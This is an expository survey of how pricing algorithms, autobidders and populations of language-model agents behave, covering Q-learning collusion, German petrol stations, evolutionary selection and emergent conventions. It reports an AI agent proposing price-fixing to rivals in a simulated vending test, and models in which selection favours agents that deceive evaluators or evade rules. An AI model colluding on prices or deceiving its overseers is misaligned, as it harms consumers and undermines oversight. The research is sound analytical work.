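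Each player's program stores one estimate of the value of investing and one of the value of keeping. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but in a fixed share of rounds it picks at random. It updates only the estimate for the action it took.

Suppose both programs are investing. Occasionally one keeps its money as an experiment, earns $3.80 and raises its estimate for keeping. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for investing, the program switches to keeping. Its partner now earns only $1.80 from investing and soon switches too, so both earn $2. Their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in nearly every round, but their estimates for investing stay high because they rarely invest and so rarely record its lower payoff. Before long, the estimates for investing are higher again, and both programs go back to investing.

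Two programs can experiment independently and still make correlated errors, because each one's payoff depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling and prove that it can keep prices high in a standard model of price competition. In a model of keyword auctions, it can lead advertisers to divide the keywords among themselves.

They also calculate how much experimentation prevents coupling when both programs start with the same estimates. Both always end up keeping their money if the share of random rounds is at least

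1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This threshold is 18% at g = 1.2 and 67% at g = 1.8. Below it, some starting estimates lead to keeping and others to the cycle. With 10% random rounds at g = 1.8, their formula implies that programs in the cycle prefer investing about 99% of the time. Equilibrium analysis predicts that nobody invests at any value of g or rate of experimentation. With unequal starting estimates, the system can be chaotic, and Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations, which hover around a similar point. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulates players that experiment at different rates.

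Coupling disappears, even with the same payoffs, if the programs update both estimates at the same speed or learn after each round what the other action would have earned.

Calvano and colleagues object to accounts of this kind. They argue that companies would probably soon drop a program that failed badly to optimise, so it would hardly concern competition authorities. This would be convincing if the failure cost the company money, but a company that earns $3.60 a round when competition would have brought it $2 may see no reason to replace its software.

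### What would tell the accounts apart?

The two accounts predict different responses to the same changes.

| Change | If sellers punish price cuts | If their learning is coupled |
|---|---|---|
| One seller briefly cuts its price | The rival retaliates, then prices recover | No deliberate retaliation |
| Programs forget past prices | Collusion ends | High prices can continue |
| Programs care only about the current round | Collusion ends | High prices can continue |
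| Programs learn what other prices would have earned | Collusion can continue | High prices end |

The behavior of Calvano's programs largely matched the punishment account's predictions in the first three rows. Banchio and Mantegazza give a proof for the last row and cite experiments in which extra feedback restored competition among learning bidders in first-price auctions.

Programs without memory priced almost competitively in Calvano's study but cooperated in Banchio and Mantegazza's. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Calvano's programs gradually stopped experimenting and chose among 15 prices, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's kept experimenting at a fixed rate and had two actions. Both mechanisms can occur, and which one does depends on software details that do not appear in the payoffs.

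Researchers also dispute whether learning of this kind is too slow to matter. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow learners and let them interact for as long as necessary, but add that prices began to rise much earlier. Companies could train programs in simulation first, but a strategy that worked against a simulated rival might fail against a real one.

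Their profit gain was at least 70% across the whole range of learning speeds and experimentation rates they tested. But they tested only one type of program, and Banchio and Mantegazza show that a different way of updating estimates can eliminate high prices.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations must report price changes to a public authority in real time, which gives researchers a detailed record and lets rivals watch one another's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used prices from 2016 to 2018 to study the software's effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

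The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in several ways within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to rivals. Stations that adopted the software might also have had better managers or faced different local conditions. To separate the software's effect from these influences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

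Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no significant change. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 38% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The estimates vary between versions of the study. Hammond and colleagues cite 28% for two-station markets, from an earlier draft. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption instead of three. In that version, margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. In the article that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in these small markets still rise only if every station adopts.

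That pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasting, because forecasting should also have helped a single adopter or a station without competitors. The timing also suggests learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, a station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match a price cut immediately has little to gain from cutting its price.

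Matching a price cut at once favours the punishment account, because coupled learners would be expected to cut prices together only after their estimates had shifted. The year's delay does not mean that the stations learned as Calvano's programs did, because even a station that changed its price every ten minutes would do so only about 53,000 times in a year.

The study cannot show what the software was doing internally. Clark and Ershov point out that competing stations may have bought the same program, which could coordinate them by pooling their data. Tenants and other plaintiffs made a similar allegation in more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. Price coordination through a common supplier would be closer to an ordinary cartel than to independent learning.

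### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without long training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as the main reason to study them separately from Q-learning programs, which take a long time to train and which competitors may exploit.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language-model agents compete in repeated pricing games. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly because they were wary of starting a price war, which is the reasoning of repeated-game theory. But seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt also affected how high prices went, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

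Some agents explicitly propose fixing prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other agents in a simulated vending business. Claude suggested common prices to its rivals and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". Incentives explain this well enough, since agreeing on prices is an obvious way for sellers who can talk to each other to raise profits.

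*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling agents in the prompt not to collude may fail when the incentives favour collusion, while rules that an outside system enforces as the agents act can reduce it. The evidence comes from an experiment with agents in Cournot markets, where companies choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the rules. A "governance graph" specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry penalties and how reviewers handle the evidence.

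They call this mechanism design, and the result fits that description because a penalty changes the profit from restricting output, while a prohibition in the prompt does not. Their diagnosis, however, is closer to the complex-systems framing. They argue that agents that each pass a safety check alone can drift into collusion as they interact, and that checks on single agents would miss this.

The comparison does not show which diagnosis is right, because enforcement both lowers the profit from collusion and interrupts the agents' interaction. A better test would separate these effects by pausing the market after suspicious behaviour without costing the agents anything. If the pause reduced collusion as much as a fine did, a change in incentives could not be the whole explanation.

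### Auctions that should encourage honest bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder that wants the largest profit can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Bidding less risks losing the item at a price worth paying, and bidding more risks paying more than it is worth.

Online advertisers usually leave bidding to software called auto-bidders, and many give it a goal such as winning as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that bidding true values is not the best strategy for this goal. In the paper's example, a bidder that bids its true values wins two items worth 8 in total and pays 7. If it multiplies all its bids by 7/6, it also wins an item worth 7 at a price of 8. It then pays 15 for items worth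 15, which still meets its target.

Hammond and colleagues cite this work as a case where bidders in a truthful auction fail to settle on their true values. But a game theorist who modeled the auto-bidders' actual goal would not have expected them to bid truthfully. The finding that matters for the complex-systems framing is that their bids may never settle.

Paes Leme and colleagues assume that each auto-bidder multiplies all its values by one number, m, and adjusts that number according to

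dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m).

Here Uᵢ is the value that bidder i wins minus what it pays. A bidder with money to spare raises its bids, and one that is overspending lowers them.

Suppose there are three bidders, A, B and C. A's bid sets the price that B pays for the item B wants most, B's sets the price C pays, and C's sets the price A pays. If A bids more, B pays more and has to lower its bids. C then pays less and raises its bids, which makes A pay more and lower its own. A's lower bids set off the opposite changes, and the bids rise and fall indefinitely. In a ring of four bidders, the market settles because high and low bids can alternate, which is impossible in a ring of three or five. With two bidders, bids that stay within bounds always settle, although which equilibrium they reach can depend on where they start.

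More complicated markets can be less predictable. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, proved that auto-bidders following this rule can imitate a chaotic electronic circuit as closely as one likes. The bids change smoothly, so the chaos has a different cause from that on the two roads, where the adjustment steps were too large. They designed the market to produce this behavior, however, and did not find chaos in a real advertising auction. They also cite guarantees that closely related bidding rules achieve at least half the best possible welfare, with welfare measured to account for advertisers' spending limits, even if bids never settle.

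### Would different auction rules help?

A designer can stop the cycles by changing what the winner pays. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that if winners pay their own bids, as in a first-price auction, these auto-bidders settle on bidding their true values whatever the structure of the market. In one simulated market, bids also settled when the price was a mix of the winner's own bid and the second-highest bid, as long as the winner's bid made up more than about 15% of the price.

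This is ordinary mechanism design, but it works only if the bidders keep using the same strategy. Multiplying every value by one number may not be the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might change their software. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which Q-learning bidders colluded in first-price auctions but learned to bid their true values in second-price ones. A first-price rule that stabilizes bidders who use a single multiplier could therefore encourage Q-learning bidders to collude.

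Aggarwal and colleagues also show that bidders with the standard goal of maximising profit can fail to learn honest bidding. They study two bidders that use multiplicative weights, the learning rule from the rock-paper-scissors example, and whose values stay the same from one auction to the next. The bidder with the higher value soon wins every time. The other then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to keep raising its bid to its true value. If the winner learns at least as fast as the loser, the loser's bid stays too low, and the seller receives less than the theory for rational bidders predicts. If the loser learns faster, a second-price auction works as intended. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that learners do come to bid honestly when their values change from round to round, because each faces varied competition.

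The remedy is to randomize the auction slightly. If the lower bidder sometimes wins, it can learn that its true value is its best bid. But randomizing also gives some items to the wrong bidder, so the seller should stop randomizing once the bidders have learned. Over T auctions, a seller who never changes the rules loses revenue on the order of T^(3/4) in the worst case, while one who changes them once, at a time fixed in advance, can reduce the loss to about √T. For a million auctions, ignoring constant factors, these losses are roughly 32,000 and 1,000.

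Game theorists deserve part of the credit for this repair. They already knew that a losing bidder in a second-price auction is indifferent between many bids, and the randomised auction gives it a strict reason to bid honestly. The revelation principle, however, concerns only whether honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in the original auction it already was. A designer has to study the learning process to discover that the outcome depends on which bidder learns faster, or that one rule change can save so much revenue.

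### What a regulator would do differently

Competition law in most countries targets communication between companies, so a company that independently adopts pricing software usually does not break it, even if prices rise. If the software raises prices by punishing rivals, Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test it in simulated markets before companies use it. Regulators could cut a competitor's price in the simulation and flag programs that retaliate to keep prices high. They could also ban particular pricing rules, which they can read in the code of conventional software. This would be harder with language models, whose pricing rules are not written down.

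A test for retaliation would not detect coupled learners. To find them, a regulator would have to examine how often a program experiments and how it updates its estimates for prices it rarely charges. Possible remedies include requiring a different updating method or having online marketplaces tell sellers what other prices would have earned. Hammond and colleagues also mention research on intervening while the programs learn and on limiting sellers to a coarser set of prices.

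The accounts can lead to opposite policies on information. German stations report their prices so that drivers can find cheap petrol, but the same data lets a station detect and match a rival's price cut. If punishment keeps prices high, regulators might want to delay competitors' access to the data, whereas if coupling keeps them high, sellers need more information. A marketplace could perhaps tell each seller what it would have earned at other prices without showing it any rival's price, but a capable program might work it out from those figures.

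If a shared supplier coordinates its customers, changing what independent programs learn would not address the cause. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities first take a census of pricing software to find out which competitors use the same product. For competitors with separate programs, a regulator could then run two tests on the same simulated market. One would force a seller's price down to check for retaliation, and the other would supply the missing profit estimates to see whether prices fall.

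## Whether selection adds anything to rational choice

Sellers can also change how a market behaves by replacing their software. A company might drop a pricing program that earns too little and copy one that earns more, even if neither program adjusts its own rules. After enough replacements, most programs in use would set profitable prices, although none had learned or calculated them.

### What counts as selection

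Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as the forces that determine which characteristics and behaviours spread and which disappear. For today's most powerful AI systems, the main one is gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. Developers and users add pressure by discarding agents that perform poorly. Agents can also copy each other's prompts and strategies, much as people pick up customs.

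Competitive pressure differs from selection because it can exist where nothing adapts. Two trading programs with fixed rules compete for the same profits, but their behaviour cannot evolve unless somebody alters or replaces them. Selection can also occur without rivals, as when a developer trains a single model.

Selection matters to the dispute over game theory because it could in principle produce behaviour that serves no agent's objective, if agents that behave that way get copied more often.

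### Hawks and doves

Biologists developed evolutionary game theory to explain, among other things, why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. In the standard example, the Hawk-Dove game, agents meet in random pairs to compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks always fight. Doves share the prize with other doves but give it up to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and injuries reduce the loser's payoff by 4, so each hawk's average payoff is −1.

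| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. The replicator equation then becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Hawks spread when they are less than half of the population and decline when they are more than half. The population settles at half hawks, where both types earn 0.5, although everyone would earn 1 if all were doves.

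Two rational players can reach the same outcome. Against an opponent who fights half the time, fighting and yielding both pay 0.5, so it is a mixed Nash equilibrium for both to fight half the time. This strategy is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. For example, a dove would earn as much as anyone else against typical members of the population, but only 1 against another dove, while a typical member would earn 1.5 against a dove.

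The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, which is different from the folk theorem for repeated games, generalises this. Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the replicator equation, and every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium. A population that starts with every strategy present can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. An all-dove population is also at a resting point, because there are no hawks to copy, but a single hawk would disturb it.

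Selection among strategies therefore often produces outcomes that game theorists had already identified. This helps them answer the objection that real agents are not rational, since copying successful strategies can lead agents to the same outcomes as reasoning. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a population will settle, and the population may cycle or become chaotic instead.

Selection can also narrow the list of equilibria. Suppose buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents, and the two populations evolve separately. The even mixture is then unstable. If buyers' agents become slightly more aggressive, sellers' agents do better by yielding, which makes aggression even more advantageous for buyers' agents. Eventually one side always fights and the other always yields. This outcome and the mixture are both Nash equilibria, so listing the equilibria would not show which one the populations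 reach.

### When dispositions evolve

In Hawk-Dove, selection acts directly on what agents do. It can also act on dispositions, which Hammond and colleagues describe as character traits that affect how an agent pursues its goals, largely regardless of what those goals are. They suggest that competitive training could favour aggression, deception or vengefulness.

Suppose some agents in the Hawk-Dove game are committed to fighting, and everyone can see which ones. The rest are flexible and choose their best response. A flexible agent yields to a committed one, since 0 is better than the −1 it would get from fighting. Two flexible agents play the mixed equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. The first committed agent therefore earns 2 in every meeting, four times what the others earn, and others will copy it. Commitment spreads until 60% of agents have it. By then 40% of meetings end in a fight, up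 from 25% in the original game, and average earnings have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

If nobody can see these dispositions, the advantage disappears. Flexible agents then respond to the population's average aggression, so they fight less as committed agents become more common, and the overall rate of fighting stays at one half. Transparency between agents, which can support cooperation in program games, can therefore also favour stubbornness.

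A game theorist can still model this as a game, with the developers as the players. Each chooses whether to build a committed agent or a flexible one, and the mixed equilibrium is 60% committed. The analyst can predict this from only the payoffs and whether agents can see each other's dispositions. Selection mainly shows that the same result could arise without any developer planning it.

### Spite

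Spite is harder to explain in terms of an agent's own earnings. Suppose an agent can give up 1 to make its only rival lose 3. An agent that maximizes its own earnings won't do it. But if a developer keeps whichever of the two agents earns more, a spiteful agent gains 2 relative to its rival and is more likely to be kept.

The advantage depends on the number of rivals. With four rivals, harming one of them lowers their average earnings by 0.75, so the spiteful agent falls 0.25 further behind the average. With three rivals, it breaks even. Selection for this kind of spite is therefore strongest in small populations, unless one act can hurt every rival at once, for example by damaging a service they all use.

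The obvious reply is to redefine the payoff as relative success, which makes the contest between the two agents a zero-sum game in which spite is the best move. An analyst can use this to forecast spite if they know before the first contest that the developer will keep the higher earner, but adopting relative payoffs only after seeing agents harm each other merely redescribes the result.

Even the successful forecast requires knowing more than the agents' objectives. The agents might be prompted to maximise their own earnings, while the developer decides which agents to keep by some other criterion. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict than those trained on absolute performance.

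### Luck and the strength of selection

In a small population, an inferior strategy can take over by chance. In a common model, a user compares their agent's earnings with those of a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's agent with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

Here d is how much more the peer's agent earns, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, users copy the peer's agent half the time, regardless of d. At a very high β, they almost always copy an agent that earns more and almost never copy one that earns less.

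Suppose ten users have the same agent, and one switches to a new agent that always earns 0.1 more. At β = 1, the new agent has about a 15% chance of eventually replacing the old one. If it earned 0.1 less, it would still have a 6% chance. At β = 10, the better agent's chance rises to 63%, and the worse agent's falls to less than one in 10,000.

Redefining the payoffs does not determine β, which is how readily people switch. Users with any of these values of β might prefer higher earnings and face the same game, but the population's future would differ depending on the value. An analyst therefore has to measure β. Hammond and colleagues note that this is possible, but that the result usually applies to only one population and setting.

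### Selection between groups

Cooperators can lose ground in every group and still become more common overall, because cooperative groups may grow faster. The standard tool for separating these effects is the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives for a simple model of selection and mutation. In slightly rearranged form, it is

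Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(f × Δz)/f̄.

The trait z could be how often an agent cooperates, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, f, is the number of copies an agent leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average difference in z between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies each agent leaves.

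The equation also works with groups in place of individuals. The covariance then measures whether more cooperative groups do better, and the last term includes any change within groups.

Two groups of four play the pot game, in which each agent contributes its unit or keeps it, and the pot is doubled and divided equally among the group. One group has three contributors, who earn 1.5 each, and a free rider, who earns 2.5. The other has one contributor, who earns 0.5, and three free riders, who earn 1.5 each. If agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings, the first group's higher total earnings raise the share of contributors by 4.2 percentage points, but the free riders' higher earnings within each group lower it by 12.5. The contributors' share falls from 50% to 41.7%. If all the contributors had been in one group and all the free riders in the other, it would have risen to 66.7%.

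A game theorist can get the same answers by working out who meets whom. In the mixed groups, contributors earn 1.25 on average and free riders earn 1.75, compared with 2 and 1 in the sorted groups. The Price equation cannot forecast anything by itself, because it is an accounting identity that holds for any data. It is useful because it makes researchers separate selection from changes that arise during copying, a distinction that matters for the experiments below.

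Selection at several levels would be a greater problem for game theory if the players themselves changed. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) notes that evolution sometimes changes the units that evolve. An analyst who fixed the list of players in advance would then be studying the wrong game.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that selection is dangerous. Its first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries weakens human control over which systems survive. Its second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, including people, whether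 or not they intend to.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others. AI generations could be very short, so large changes might take far less time than in biology.

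The second premise rests partly on examples. In one, a company tells its agent never to break the law, and another company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will generally outperform the first, so other companies copy it. Making some agents safe would not solve the problem if less constrained agents displaced them. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that support altruism among people would also work for AI, and argues that AI development does not favour altruism.

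Much of this is an ordinary social dilemma between companies, which a game theorist could analyse without mentioning evolution. Selection adds a way that selfish agents can become common without anyone wanting them or any agent reasoning its way to selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, parents pass on small, undirected variations to their offspring. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, redesign systems in large leaps and choose changes for their expected effects. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich think a ruthless market need not produce ruthless AI, but agree that AI systems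 reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They worry more about ecosystem scenarios, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such scenarios are further away than they suggest.

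Selection may also have too little variation to work on. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that ruthless strategies would probably win if developers drew agents at random from all possible designs. But developers will probably explore only a tiny fraction of those designs, because of computing costs and their habit of building on earlier models.

Human control of reproduction would not be enough if the humans selected for the wrong thing. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Fitness need not rise, since an AI might design a worse successor. But it converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of near-copies of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection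 then favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AIs.

Selfishness is not inevitable in such models either. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits people reduces AI systems' immediate reproduction but makes people better able to support those systems. Selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because that mixture gives the fastest long-run growth. But if the AI systems target their aligned behaviour too inaccurately, selection favours none of it.

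### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment on selection among language-model agents. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received twice as many. No pair met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had done in the previous round and some of the behaviour that led up to it. After the 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The process ran for ten generations, five times per model.

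Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o grew less generous and ended up with the fewest resources. Hammond and colleagues' summary of the experiment wrongly places Gemini last. When agents could spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's, Claude's groups did better still. Gemini's groups did worse because their agents punished recipients in about 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude.

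Cooperation also failed in two of Claude's five runs. Average donations in the first generation were 44% and 47% in those runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold below which a group is bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish one, but the pattern resembles that of a system with two basins of attraction.

In theory, cooperation of this kind might be fragile. Suppose agents donate only to those with a good record. If a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as what the donor gives up, this strategy can keep out free riders as long as donors know the recipient's record more than half the time. But agents that donate to everyone do just as well while there are no free riders, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once they are common, free riders can invade. Equilibrium analysis could miss this danger,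 because no agent gains by switching to donating to everyone.

It is less clear that selection caused Claude's improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, these differences between new agents and survivors are part of the copying term, not the covariance between generosity and survival. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could have reasoned about how to survive. The experiment therefore combines selection, biased copying and strategic thinking.

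### Agents that did not know the rules

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these influences. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per answer. Bankrupt agents left the market, and the experimenters replaced each one with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

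In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, accuracy did not affect pay, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy, no feedback and no memory. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

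| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

When tokens cost money, the surviving prompts told agents to stay silent and show no working. Without working, the model usually got the sum wrong. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. Biased copying cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because accuracy drifted upwards under random replacement, though the rise was not statistically significant.

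The market charged for work and ignored errors, so anyone who knew that accuracy required tokens could have predicted that answers would become more careless. But the usual explanation, that agents respond to incentives, cannot apply here, because the agents did not know what the incentives were. An evaluator who searched their reasoning for greed or deception would have found neither.

The payment rule is also not enough to predict which unpriced traits will change. Accuracy fell because of how this model does arithmetic. Other links between priced and unpriced traits may be harder to foresee, and finding them requires studying the model as well as the market. The experiment was limited to one model and one task, and the agents never interacted directly. In many real markets, customers would notice wrong answers and stop paying, so the danger is greater where nobody checks the answers.

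Pilgrim's result also weakens the comparison with domestication. People wrote the market's rules and controlled reproduction completely, but still bred mostly useless agents. Breeders have to test for the traits they want, not only for those that cost money.

### Hundreds of agents and their users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection by users in much larger populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code. The resulting 9,216 strategies could play thousands of games without further calls to the models.

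The games lasted 20 rounds. The first was the pot game with the pot doubled. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, agents harvested a shared resource that could collapse. Agents were anonymous and could not communicate, though they could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, who played in groups of 4 or 64. After four games, each user compared results with a random peer and might copy that peer's choice of model and attitude. The simulation used the copying rule described above, with β = 1 and results scaled from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible gap led to copying only 73% of the time. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% at the group's worst possible total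 to 100% at its best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, users moved to selfish agents and almost everyone ended up worse off. The 23% in the threshold game fits this pattern, because a group of 64 scores about 24% even when nobody contributes.

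Standard equilibrium analysis again predicts no contributions to the pot at either group size. Everyone knows which round is last, so no one gains by contributing in that round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Yet welfare in groups of 4 reached 65%.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective users, who do well together and attract imitators. Their own check gives this explanation only limited support. If chance groupings produced the result, playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 should have weakened it, because luck averages out over more games. But in the pot game, the Collective share stayed at 40% and welfare fell only from 65% to 63%.

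Incentives may explain more of the difference, since a contributor again gets back more of each unit contributed in a small group (half in a group of 4, about 3% in a group of 64). Random switching alone would keep half the users Collective, so the 40% in the pot game suggests that selection still worked weakly against them.

A game theorist could also object that the users chose from only six combinations of model and attitude, rather than from all possible strategies. An empirical game-theoretic analysis of these six would show how much of the outcome the payoffs explain without the copying process, but Willis and colleagues do not report one.

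The intensity of selection would still matter. For groups of 64 in the pot game, welfare was 19% at β = 0.25, 4% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 4, with the same payoffs each time. Slower imitation would have helped somewhat, without a fine or any other change to the game. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which might slow imitation among real users.

Slower imitation did not help everywhere. In groups of 4 sharing a resource, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cut the share of Collective users from 61% to 12% but raised welfare from 83% to 94%. At β = 4, 87% of users had chosen Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and the strategies Gemini produced under that instruction preserved the resource well in small groups.

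## Whether groups of agents have properties that incentives do not explain

In the selection experiments, a researcher could describe a whole population by counting how many members used each strategy. Groups of AI agents may also have properties that such a count would miss, which researchers usually call emergent. The word covers several claims that need different evidence: that a group's behaviour can be hard to predict from its members, that a group can do things none of its members can do alone, and, the strongest claim, that a group can have a goal of its own.

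### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau made the claim about prediction precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Patterns in the Game of Life, where simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, are a standard example. A strongly emergent property would give the system causal powers that do not come from its parts and their interactions. Bedau considered strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and none of the evidence on AI agents requires it.

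In discussing emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues apply to groups a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to say a system has a goal when this helps predict its behavior. A chess program passes, whatever goes on inside it, because assuming it is trying to win lets people predict many of its moves. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues said they knew of no example of risky collective agency among advanced AI agents.

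### Conventions without a leader

Language models that meet only in pairs can develop conventions that spread through a population. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Two agents each choose a name without seeing the other's choice, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they differ. Agents remember only their own recent encounters. Populations nevertheless settled on a single name, and some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference. Minorities of agents committed to a different name could overturn an established convention.

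Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the effect of group size using a version with two words. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated populations by drawing choices from those probabilities. The results closely matched runs with the models themselves.

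Interacting in groups of 24 changed the agents' preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups favoured "Mexican" over "American" more strongly than single agents did. They also favoured "African" over "White", although single agents were neutral, and "gay" over "straight", although single agents leaned towards "straight". Groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", even though single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preference.

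Larger groups were more predictable. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

Arithmetic explains part of the size effect. If each agent has a 60% chance of choosing a particular word first, that word starts with a majority in 68% of groups of 5, 85% of groups of 25 and 98% of groups of 101. But this can't explain why a group would go against its members' initial preference.

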